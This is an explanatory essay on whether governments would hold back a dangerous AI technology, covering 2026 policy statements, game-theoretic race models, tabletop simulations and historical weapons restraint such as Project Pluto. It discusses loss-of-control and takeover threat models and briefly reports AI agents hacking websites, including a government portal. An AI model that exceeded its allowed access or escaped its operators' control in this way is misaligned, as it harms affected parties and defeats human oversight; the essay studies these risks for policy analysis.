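# Would states hold back a dangerous AI technology? The argument and the historical precedents

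## What is being claimed when people say states would hold back?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that an actor could have and expects to gain from. Some people expect states to show restraint over a dangerous AI technology, because it would endanger its owner too and because governments have renounced dangerous technologies before. Others expect rivalry and profit to push states into deploying it anyway.

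In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Donald Trump rejected the idea a day later. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before major incidents occur. (An incident that stops short of catastrophe but alerts governments and the public to a larger future danger is called a warning shot.) In this case, the companies asked for a slowdown and the government refused. Companies and states face different pressures, so a company's decision to shelve a product is weak evidence of what a government would do with the same product.

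Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a government that gave up the military benefits might also have to give up some of the civilian ones. The rest of the argument concerns systems built for military use, especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

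### Four decisions

The word "restraint" covers four decisions, and evidence about one of them can be poor evidence about another.

- Not developing: the state never builds the technology, though it could. With AI this might mean never training a model above some level of capability.
- Not deploying: the state researches, builds or tests the technology but does not put it into operational use. "Deployment" means only that last step.
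- Not using: the technology is in service and commanders leave it alone. Fear of retaliation may explain this, or a taboo, which is a shared norm so strong that people treat using the weapon as unthinkable rather than merely costly.
- Withdrawing: the state takes the technology out of use after deploying it, usually because the harm has become plain.

A government that declines to develop a technology acts on a forecast and gives up a benefit it has never measured. If it instead withdraws the technology after deploying it, it has evidence of the harm, but by then budgets, careers and war plans may depend on the technology. AI also shortens the step from development to deployment, because a trained model is a file that a state can copy and put to work quickly. A state that promises to build a model but not deploy it therefore gives up fairly little.

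A state that keeps a technology from others is not restraining itself. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrain China by limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. Days later Trump rejected restraint at home, telling the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

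### Who bears the harm

Suppose an army fields an AI targeting system that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones. The harm falls on the state that deployed it, and both sides of the dispute predict that the army would repair or shelve the system. The army needs no treaty or trust in its enemies to do this, and it benefits if a rival fields an equally bad system. Cases like this do little to settle the dispute, because a state that drops a weapon for not working gives up no expected advantage. The prediction is less certain if the system makes occasional mistakes but still wins battles, because commanders may decide to accept the mistakes.

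Suppose an intelligence agency builds an AI tool that finds and exploits flaws in software. A copy leaks, and criminals use it against hospitals and businesses abroad. The agency has already collected its intelligence, while rivals and third parties suffer most of the damage. The argument that no government wants a weapon that harms its owner barely applies here, so anyone who predicts restraint needs another reason, such as reprisals, legal liability, angry allies or the chance that the tool will be used against the agency's own country.

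People worry most about harm to everyone, and the standard example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Small incidents that somewhat resemble this have already happened. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents (AI tools that carry out tasks online) hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. In the feared version, the system is so capable that nobody could contain it.

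The prediction then depends on what leaders believe. A government would have no motive to switch on a system it was sure would destroy it, but it might be tempted if it put the chance at one in twenty. It would also have to think about its rivals, because a runaway system does shared harm, meaning damage that falls on other countries, or on everyone, as well as on the state that deploys it. A rival's system could kill the government's citizens as surely as its own could, so a government that holds back alone gives up the whole benefit and escapes only part of the risk.

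Two terms from the study of conflict describe the situation. A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to go ahead if it does not. Formal models are needed to determine which payoffs AI offers, but if the rivalry is an assurance game, then verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, is very important. Trust was low in 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who saw even the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China.

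### The case for expecting restraint

The optimistic claim is that states would hold back because governments, and the people who run them, want to survive. No government wants a weapon that harms its owner, and a technology that threatens everybody threatens its owner too. On this view, rivalry is no reason to build it, since nobody would be left to enjoy the victory. Optimists can also argue that history shows more restraint than people assume. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that governments and others delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that people at the time had thought inevitable.

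An early statement came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a 2000 magazine essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He thought no shield against these technologies would work. In a passage that Verfassungsblog reproduces, he concluded that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He was encouraged by the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, described him as calling for public discussion of the risks, including the possibility that researchers would voluntarily give up some lines of work.

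Joy was saying what people ought to do, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil attacked him on whether they would do it. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil held that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the sensible response. If he was right that they were inevitable, relinquishment is not an option, however good the reasons for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they predict that a leader who understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead. He would want a treaty and would help to enforce it, out of fear for his own life. They suggest that people who imagine a country cheating are really imagining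 leaders who have not grasped the danger.

Some people who argue that states would hold back concede that a state might be reckless enough to build AI if it had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They deny that the odds are like that, but accept that a government might believe so. They predict restraint among leaders who think building it would mean near-certain death, which is a much narrower claim than restraint among leaders who see a serious risk. They leave open whether leaders will come to hold this belief. They also don't rely on every leader holding it, since they want monitoring and, if necessary, military force against a state determined to press on.

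Their precedents bear differently on the four decisions. They point out that North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons and still has not used them, because it understands that a nuclear war has no winners. This is evidence that a state might hold back from using a dangerous technology, but it counts against the claim that states would hold back from developing one, because North Korea did build the bomb. A nuclear warhead can sit in a silo for decades without hurting anyone, whereas on their account a superintelligence would be lethal almost as soon as it existed, so states would have to hold back at the development stage. They also cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, which is an example of one state stopping another, though it does support their point that outside pressure could hold back a government that remained unpersuaded.

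### The case against

The sceptical claim starts from selection among competing states. Those that adopt useful technology gain wealth and power at the expense of those that do not. A government may sincerely dislike a technology, and may be right about the risks, but if its rivals adopt it and prosper, the government will have to follow them or lose the ability to decide such things for itself. Over time the world fills up with states that have adopted the technology, whatever they intended.

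Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained the theory behind this in a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He calls it military–economic adaptationism. It grew out of an academic dispute over technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own path and carries society along. Critics of that view had studied inventions closely and found only people making choices. Dafoe thinks both sides were right about something, but at different scales. A group can choose as it likes locally, but every way of life needs resources, which brings the group into economic competition, and sooner or later it faces a neighbour's army. Dafoe answers the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

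The mechanism does not need constant war, because governments imagine defeat and adapt in advance. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the spread of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. Their argument is about technology in general, so it supports the claim that this pressure exists but does not show that it outweighs concern about a known danger.

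Dafoe's main case is Japan. He says the government under the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted roughly two hundred years. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, then a rushed effort to learn Western industry. Japan's choice lasted until the West forced it to change. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, added that Japan had so much freedom only because it was an island and hard to invade.

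The Tokugawa case can also be read more hopefully. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a delay of eighty years before superintelligence might well be enough, and by that standard the Tokugawa restraint, which lasted two centuries, would be a clear success. So part of the disagreement is about how long restraint has to last to count as holding back.

The claim is also about what competition selects for. The slogan "whatever the risk" goes further than Dafoe's theory, which predicts the spread of technology that gives an advantage, and a targeting system that shoots at its own side gives none. Harm that has already occurred puts a state at a competitive disadvantage, but a danger that has not yet materialised does not. If a state takes a one-in-twenty gamble with everyone's lives and happens to survive, its rivals will think it worth copying. The sceptical claim is therefore strongest where harm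 is delayed, uncertain and shared. In Dafoe's scheme, a further layer of selection sits above military and economic competition, so a civilisation that wins all its contests can still fail because it cannot live within its environment. He also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

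American officials have given many such warnings. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two days later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Trump had already acted on this concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead.

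These statements show competitive pressure, but they do not show a government deploying something it believes to be catastrophic, because Trump does not appear to believe that. In the same September remarks he said that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that won't happen". Yudkowsky and Soares could say that he simply has not been persuaded. A sceptic could answer that a leader who badly wants to win will find the warnings hard to believe, so the rivalry causes harm before anyone weighs the risk.

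The premise that slowing down means falling behind is also open to challenge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work so closely, for instance by training on the output of American models. If American companies held back new models for six months, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Slowing down may therefore shrink the American lead less than officials assume. But governments act on what they believe, so the fear of falling behind can stop them from holding back even when it is mistaken.

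States in a race can still accept some kinds of limit. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two positions are compatible because the agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit its development.

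### What each side has to show

To support the optimistic claim, a precedent must involve a technology that worked or that the government thought would work. The government must have expected an advantage from it and had rivals who could adopt it. Officials must also have held back at least partly because of the danger. If they held back because the technology cost too much or because they already had something better, their restraint was ordinary good sense and is weak evidence about AI. A precedent for holding back over loss of control must meet a higher standard: the harm must have threatened everyone, and the decision to stop must have come before anybody built the technology. A weapon that states stockpiled but never fired falls short of this standard.

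Sceptics need examples of governments that understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Officials who deployed something harmful in ignorance failed to recognise the danger, and better science or an earlier warning might have stopped them. Sceptics also need to say in advance which technologies are too useful for states to resist. If they call every renounced weapon useless after the fact, no renunciation could ever count against them. Optimists can dismiss counterexamples too, by saying that the leaders of every government that pressed on had not really understood the danger.

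The best check on both of these moves is what officials wrote and said before the outcome was known. If a general staff wanted a weapon, had tests showing that it worked, and lost the argument to people who feared the consequences, it is hard to maintain that the weapon was useless. Likewise, if a minister read an accurate account of the harm before signing the order, ignorance does not explain the decision.

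## Why would a state deploy something it believes to be dangerous?

A government that accurately understands the danger may still deploy the technology, because holding back has drawbacks too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare deploying with holding back. The example below uses invented numbers, but the published models are based on the same trade-off.

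Two states, A and B, each have a military AI system ready. Each must deploy it or hold back without knowing what the other will do. A state that deploys alone gains 10, and the state left behind loses 20. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out. Each deployment also carries an independent chance, p, of a catastrophe that costs both states 100. (A second catastrophe adds nothing to the cost of the first.)

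### Three levels of risk

Suppose p is 5 percent. If A deploys alone, it gains 10 and runs a 5 percent chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 10 − 5 = 5. B's is −20 − 5 = −25. If both deploy, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, and each state's expected payoff is −9.75. In the tables, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| p = 5% | B holds back | B deploys |
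|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −25, 5 |
| A deploys | 5, −25 | −9.75, −9.75 |

A does better by deploying, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 0, and if B deploys, A gets −9.75 instead of −25. The same is true for B, so both deploy, and each expects −9.75 when both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments know they are running nearly a one-in-ten risk of disaster, but neither can improve its position by stopping alone.

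| p = 20% | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −40, −10 |
| A deploys | −10, −40 | −36, −36 |

At 20 percent, a state that deploys alone expects to lose 10, so if A trusts B to hold back, A holds back too. But if A expects B to deploy, A expects to lose 40 by holding back and 36 by deploying, so it deploys as well. This is an assurance game, in which it is stable for both states to hold back and also stable for both to deploy, although each then expects to lose 36. A government that deploys here would rather nobody used the technology, but it goes ahead because it expects its rival to.

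| p = 30% | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −50, −20 |
| A deploys | −20, −50 | −51, −51 |

At 30 percent, a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, though only just. If the rival deploys, the state gets −50 by holding back and −51 by deploying too.

Two comparisons determine where the game changes. If B holds back, deploying is worth 10 − 100p to A, which is positive only when p is below 10 percent. If B deploys, A gets −20 − 100p by holding back and −100(2p − p²) by deploying too. Deploying is better when 100p(1 − p) is less than 20, meaning that the expected loss from the risk A adds to B's is smaller than the loss from being left behind. The smaller solution of p(1 − p) = 0.2 is (1 − √0.2)/2, or about 27.6 percent. Below 10 percent both states deploy, between 10 and 27.6 percent they play an assurance game, and just above 27.6 percent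 both hold back.

The equation has another solution at about 72.4 percent. Above that, a state would again prefer to deploy if its rival did, because catastrophe is so likely that its own deployment hardly adds to the risk. Neither state would want to deploy alone at that level of risk, but a government convinced that its rival was about to deploy might decide to deploy too.

In an assurance game, whether a state should hold back depends on how sure it is that its rival will too. If p is 12 percent, it needs to be at least 83 percent sure. The threshold falls to 29 percent when p is 20 percent, and to about 8 percent when p is 25 percent. Verification therefore has to be very good when the danger is moderate but can be fairly loose when it is severe.

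### Who bears the harm, and how much there is to win

If the catastrophe struck only other countries, p would not affect the deployer's expected payoff, and both states would deploy at any level of risk. If it struck only the state that deployed, the upper threshold would fall from 27.6 to 20 percent, because a state that held back would then avoid all of the risk, not just part of it.

Competition can lead a state to accept a great deal of harm even within its own borders. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) mention the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The United States kept flying the aircraft, which still gave it an advantage.

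The thresholds also depend on how much each state stands to gain or lose. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right, the stakes in the example are too high. Halving them, so that a sole deployer gains 5 and the state left behind loses 10, lowers the thresholds to 5 percent and about 11.3 percent. A 20 percent risk, which produced an assurance game before, would then make both states hold back.

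On the other hand, the example leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI in medicine or industry, which both states would enjoy even if both deployed. Including them would raise the thresholds. These benefits could be large for a dual-use technology, so a government might accept a risk it would refuse for a weapon with no other use.

### When the two states disagree about the risk

So far both states have agreed on p. If they disagree, one complacent state is enough to start a race, and the more worried state will join it despite the danger it sees. Suppose A puts p at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent, and each knows the other's view. A deploys whatever B does. B knows this, and by its own estimate it gets −40 if it holds back and −36 if it deploys, so it deploys too. If A had also put p at 20 percent, both states could have held back and gotten 0.

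If B instead puts the risk at 30 percent, it holds back and A deploys alone. A then expects to gain 5, while B expects −50, the worst result it could get by holding back, and is still exposed to the danger from A's system.

A race can also start when neither state is complacent. If both put the risk, p, at 20 percent but each thinks the other puts it at 5 percent, each expects the other to deploy and so deploys too, even though both wanted to hold back. Talks, such as those the United States and China held in 2026, could change this result without either side learning anything new about the technology, provided each came to believe what the other said about its fears.

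### Races in which states choose how careful to be

A real government also decides how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that decision. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, where s is its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

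Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e, where s is the teams' safety level and e is the enmity between them. The cut also adds risk, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Balancing the two gives a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk disappears.

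Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with e = 1 each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate.

In the model, "enmity" (e) is how much a team minds losing to a rival, as a share of how much it minds disaster. A government that regards disaster as ten times worse than losing has an e of 0.1, however much it loathes the other side. If two such governments don't know their capabilities, the formula predicts full safety unless μ is below 0.2, a level at which skill hardly matters and cutting corners is almost the only way to win. So the model doesn't show that states will race to disaster, and it predicts a lot of caution if leaders dread catastrophe far more than defeat, as optimists expect.

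*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when m is 6, and more than 99 percent when m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety may then decide who wins, whereas a state gains little by being reckless when luck matters more.

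They also found that openness about capabilities can either reduce or increase the danger. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the case they plot, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous after that. It is safest if states don't even know their own capability. That is no use as a policy, but it may describe the early years of a technology, when nobody knows what will work.

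Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as one example of a state taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of the missiles, compared with its own 40. But by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000, most of them after it learned the truth, so the mistake can't fully explain the buildup. The danger in that race was also mainly war, whereas their model concerns accidents with a new technology. The case shows that a false belief can speed up a race, but it is only a loose test of the model.

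Stafford and colleagues added the passage of time in a draft model where two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits long enough can deploy safely, unless its rival deploys first. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states regard a shared disaster as worse than losing.

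According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a race between two states is most dangerous when they are level, provided that they are only moderately hostile or that the state behind, the laggard, is not very capable. The laggard then waits until it has caught up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand. The leader sometimes takes more risk as well, since winning quickly is one way to stop the laggard from causing a disaster. The danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely, so keeping such a rival one step behind can make the race more dangerous.

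The model also gives a reason to be careful with partial safety improvements. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster. Above about 20 percent, a state that is ahead or behind waits, and if the two are level they use weaker versions. So an improvement that cut the risk from 25 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start deploying the powerful versions they had been afraid to use. Further improvements beyond that point would reduce the danger, and reducing enmity never increases it.

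A laggard might also accept a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because no outside power enforces the pact, both sides have to gain from keeping it.

### The argument that the race is misdescribed

People who want the United States to race often describe the situation as close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint by one side hands victory to the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes that passage in order to dispute the comparison.

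*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the assumptions of those who favour it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own government, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Some of these dangers don't depend on faulty engineering, so a state that trusts its engineers still has to consider them.

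Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could survive imperfect monitoring.

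This argument depends mostly on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a "non-negligible" probability of disaster as enough to make both states prefer restraint, but in the worked example both states still deploy at a risk of 5 percent, which is hardly negligible. Katzke and Futerman could answer that they assume states put survival above everything, which means setting the loss from a catastrophe far above 100. If the loss is 1,000, the lower threshold in the example falls to 1 percent, and a 5 percent risk is enough to stop both states. However, on their assumptions, being at an enemy's mercy is also the worst thing that can happen to a state, and the fear of that can outweigh the fear of an accident.

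They accept this, and give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, although it believes it is taking a 10 percent risk with human survival. The comparison assumes that developing superintelligence first removes the danger from China. If the United States believed that China would stop if the United States did, the 20 percent would shrink towards zero and holding back would be the better choice.

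*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The key quantity, C, is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning safely would be. When the winner takes everything, the states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas make a race the only stable outcome if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 the states play a game of trust, and above 8.9 both pause. When uncertainty about the technology is greater (σ = 0.2), states have less reason to race, and the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

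Another possibility when one state is well ahead is that the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and it resembles the frustrated laggard in Stafford's model. It is a problem for the hope that a confident leader could slow down on its own and others would follow.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the suggestion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume rests on evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. That evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration issued an order on AI safety and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley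 Park in Britain. But in February 2025, as Abiri recounts, Vice President J.D. Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The American government may have become less worried over this period, even as the public became more so.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also studied how the two descriptions fit together. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines both in one model and includes what states earn along the way and what they believe about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared risks that build up over time to a race model, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. So there is fairly wide agreement that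 with enough shared danger the situation is no longer a race, but people disagree about whether the danger is that large and whether governments will believe it is.

### Doubt and confidence among the people who decide

One reply to Katzke and Futerman is that leaders may not believe the risk is serious, as Trump apparently does not. A president who puts p near zero is playing the 5 percent game or an easier one, even if experts' estimates imply a different game.

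A leader may also accept that the technology is dangerous but trust his own safeguards. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. Deploying alone then looks worth 5. If both deploy, each expects −24, which is still better than the −40 it expects if only its rival deploys. So both deploy, and if the true risk is 20 percent for each system, each faces an expected loss of 36. Warnings about reckless foreigners make this worse, because each side takes them as a reason to deploy its own, supposedly safer, system first.

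The person deciding may also have different payoffs from the country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats nations as single rational actors, while a ruling party in the United States is also trying to win the next election. Abiri thinks the case for deregulation persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. A leader who gets credit for winning now and expects any disaster to come after he leaves office will accept a higher risk of disaster than his country should.

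The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, went ahead even though some of the people involved feared a catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear reaction might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller and others kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945, and attribute the decision to continue partly to fear of a German bomb.

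That fear explains why the United States started the project. It explains the test less well, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, though the war with Japan continued. A government that has built something for a race may go on after its rival has dropped out, and none of the models above includes this kind of momentum. The physicists had also mostly satisfied themselves that the risk was tiny, so the case is evidence that a state will run a very small risk to everyone, but it is little evidence about whether a state would run a risk of 5 or 20 percent.

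### What players did in simulated races

No government has yet faced the choice in the worked example, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that began in 2018, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

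The players usually raced. Teams playing companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority among themselves. The companies tended to side with their own countries. Cyberattacks were widespread, and stealing AI models or secret methods was among the most common moves. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one side did lose the race, it often used military force to stop the winner from deploying. Katzke and Futerman expect something close to this, but in the worked example a state can only deploy or hold back, and cannot attack its rival's programme.

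Players made agreements to slow down and concentrate on safety, usually after governments intervened. But trust was hard to establish even with an agreement, and deception was common. Governments tended to make policy slowly and in reaction to events. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war between the great powers, and more convinced that a workable agreement would have to guarantee each side's independence.

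These results are based on the recollections of three senior facilitators, gathered in a structured exercise led by an independent expert, so they don't give the share of games that ended in each way. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and built the game around conditions that resemble a race, so it is weak evidence that a race would happen. It is better evidence of what people do once they believe they are in one, although players face no real consequences if they take a catastrophic risk and it goes wrong. The players' difficulties with trust are harder to attribute to the design, since the rules let them cooperate and good endings nearly always depended on it.

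## Have states left promising but dangerous technologies unbuilt?

Governments have sometimes turned down weapons they could have built, and we can learn more from their reasons than from the choices of players in a game. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been collecting such decisions. His preliminary list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more investigation. It includes restraint that an actor chose alone, that several actors coordinated, and that outsiders imposed. He also gave each case what he described as subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI.

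His essay for Verfassungsblog gives no rule for finding or selecting cases, so the 160 examples can't be used to estimate how often states hold back. Some of them don't involve a state choosing to hold back a technology. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are more relevant. Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built.

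Maas argues that any such list is probably too short. People remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and the arms control agreements that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record. Some technologies are so absent from the modern world that nobody realises they were ever an option. Historians who do find a record of a decision may misread it, assuming that the state held back only because the technology could never have worked. If Maas is right, restraint is more common than it looks, and people who call technological races inevitable are generalising from the races they happen to remember.

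Five cases from the weapons world show how much of this holds up.

### Project Pluto

In 1957 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, began Project Pluto to develop the engine for a Supersonic Low-Altitude Missile. The engine was a ramjet, in which the missile's own speed forces air into the engine, where heat expands the air and drives it out of the back. Pluto's ramjet would get this heat from a small nuclear reactor instead of burning fuel as an ordinary ramjet does, so the missile would not run out of fuel on the way to a distant target. The missile would have crossed enemy territory at treetop height and dropped several nuclear bombs, according to *The flying crowbar*, a history in the magazine Air and Space Smithsonian.

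The engine worked in a ground test in May 1964, when its reactor produced 513 megawatts and the equivalent of 35,000 pounds of thrust. Theodore Merkle, the project's technical leader, had said in 1958 that engineers already knew enough to build it. "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" he said, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* in July 1964.

On 1 July 1964 the commission and the Air Force cancelled the project, which had cost $260 million. A fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) gives two reasons. First, some in the military worried about the danger to American allies, because the missile would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its flight path before it dropped any bombs. Second, the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could do the same job. *SLAM*, a page on a heritage site for the company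 that worked on the airframe, adds that the Defense and State Departments thought the weapon "too provocative". Many people believed the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build one too.

It is hard to say how much each reason counted. The danger to people on the ground was part of the design, and the United States had still paid for the project for seven years. By 1964, however, ballistic missiles had become reliable and, as Chapman University's *Project Pluto* notes, no existing defence could stop them. This suggests that redundancy was the decisive reason. But the danger also became more pressing as the project advanced, since the next step was to fly a working reactor. The "provocative" explanation deserves some caution, because a contractor would prefer people to think its missile was cancelled for being too threatening rather than for being unnecessary.

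Congress cut the project's funding out of impatience, not fear. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that the government had spent more than $200 million while letting the work proceed slowly. The committee reduced the next budget to cover only the remaining ground tests and demanded a decision within a year on whether to fly the engine. Most members agreed with Merkle that it could be built.

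### Russia's version

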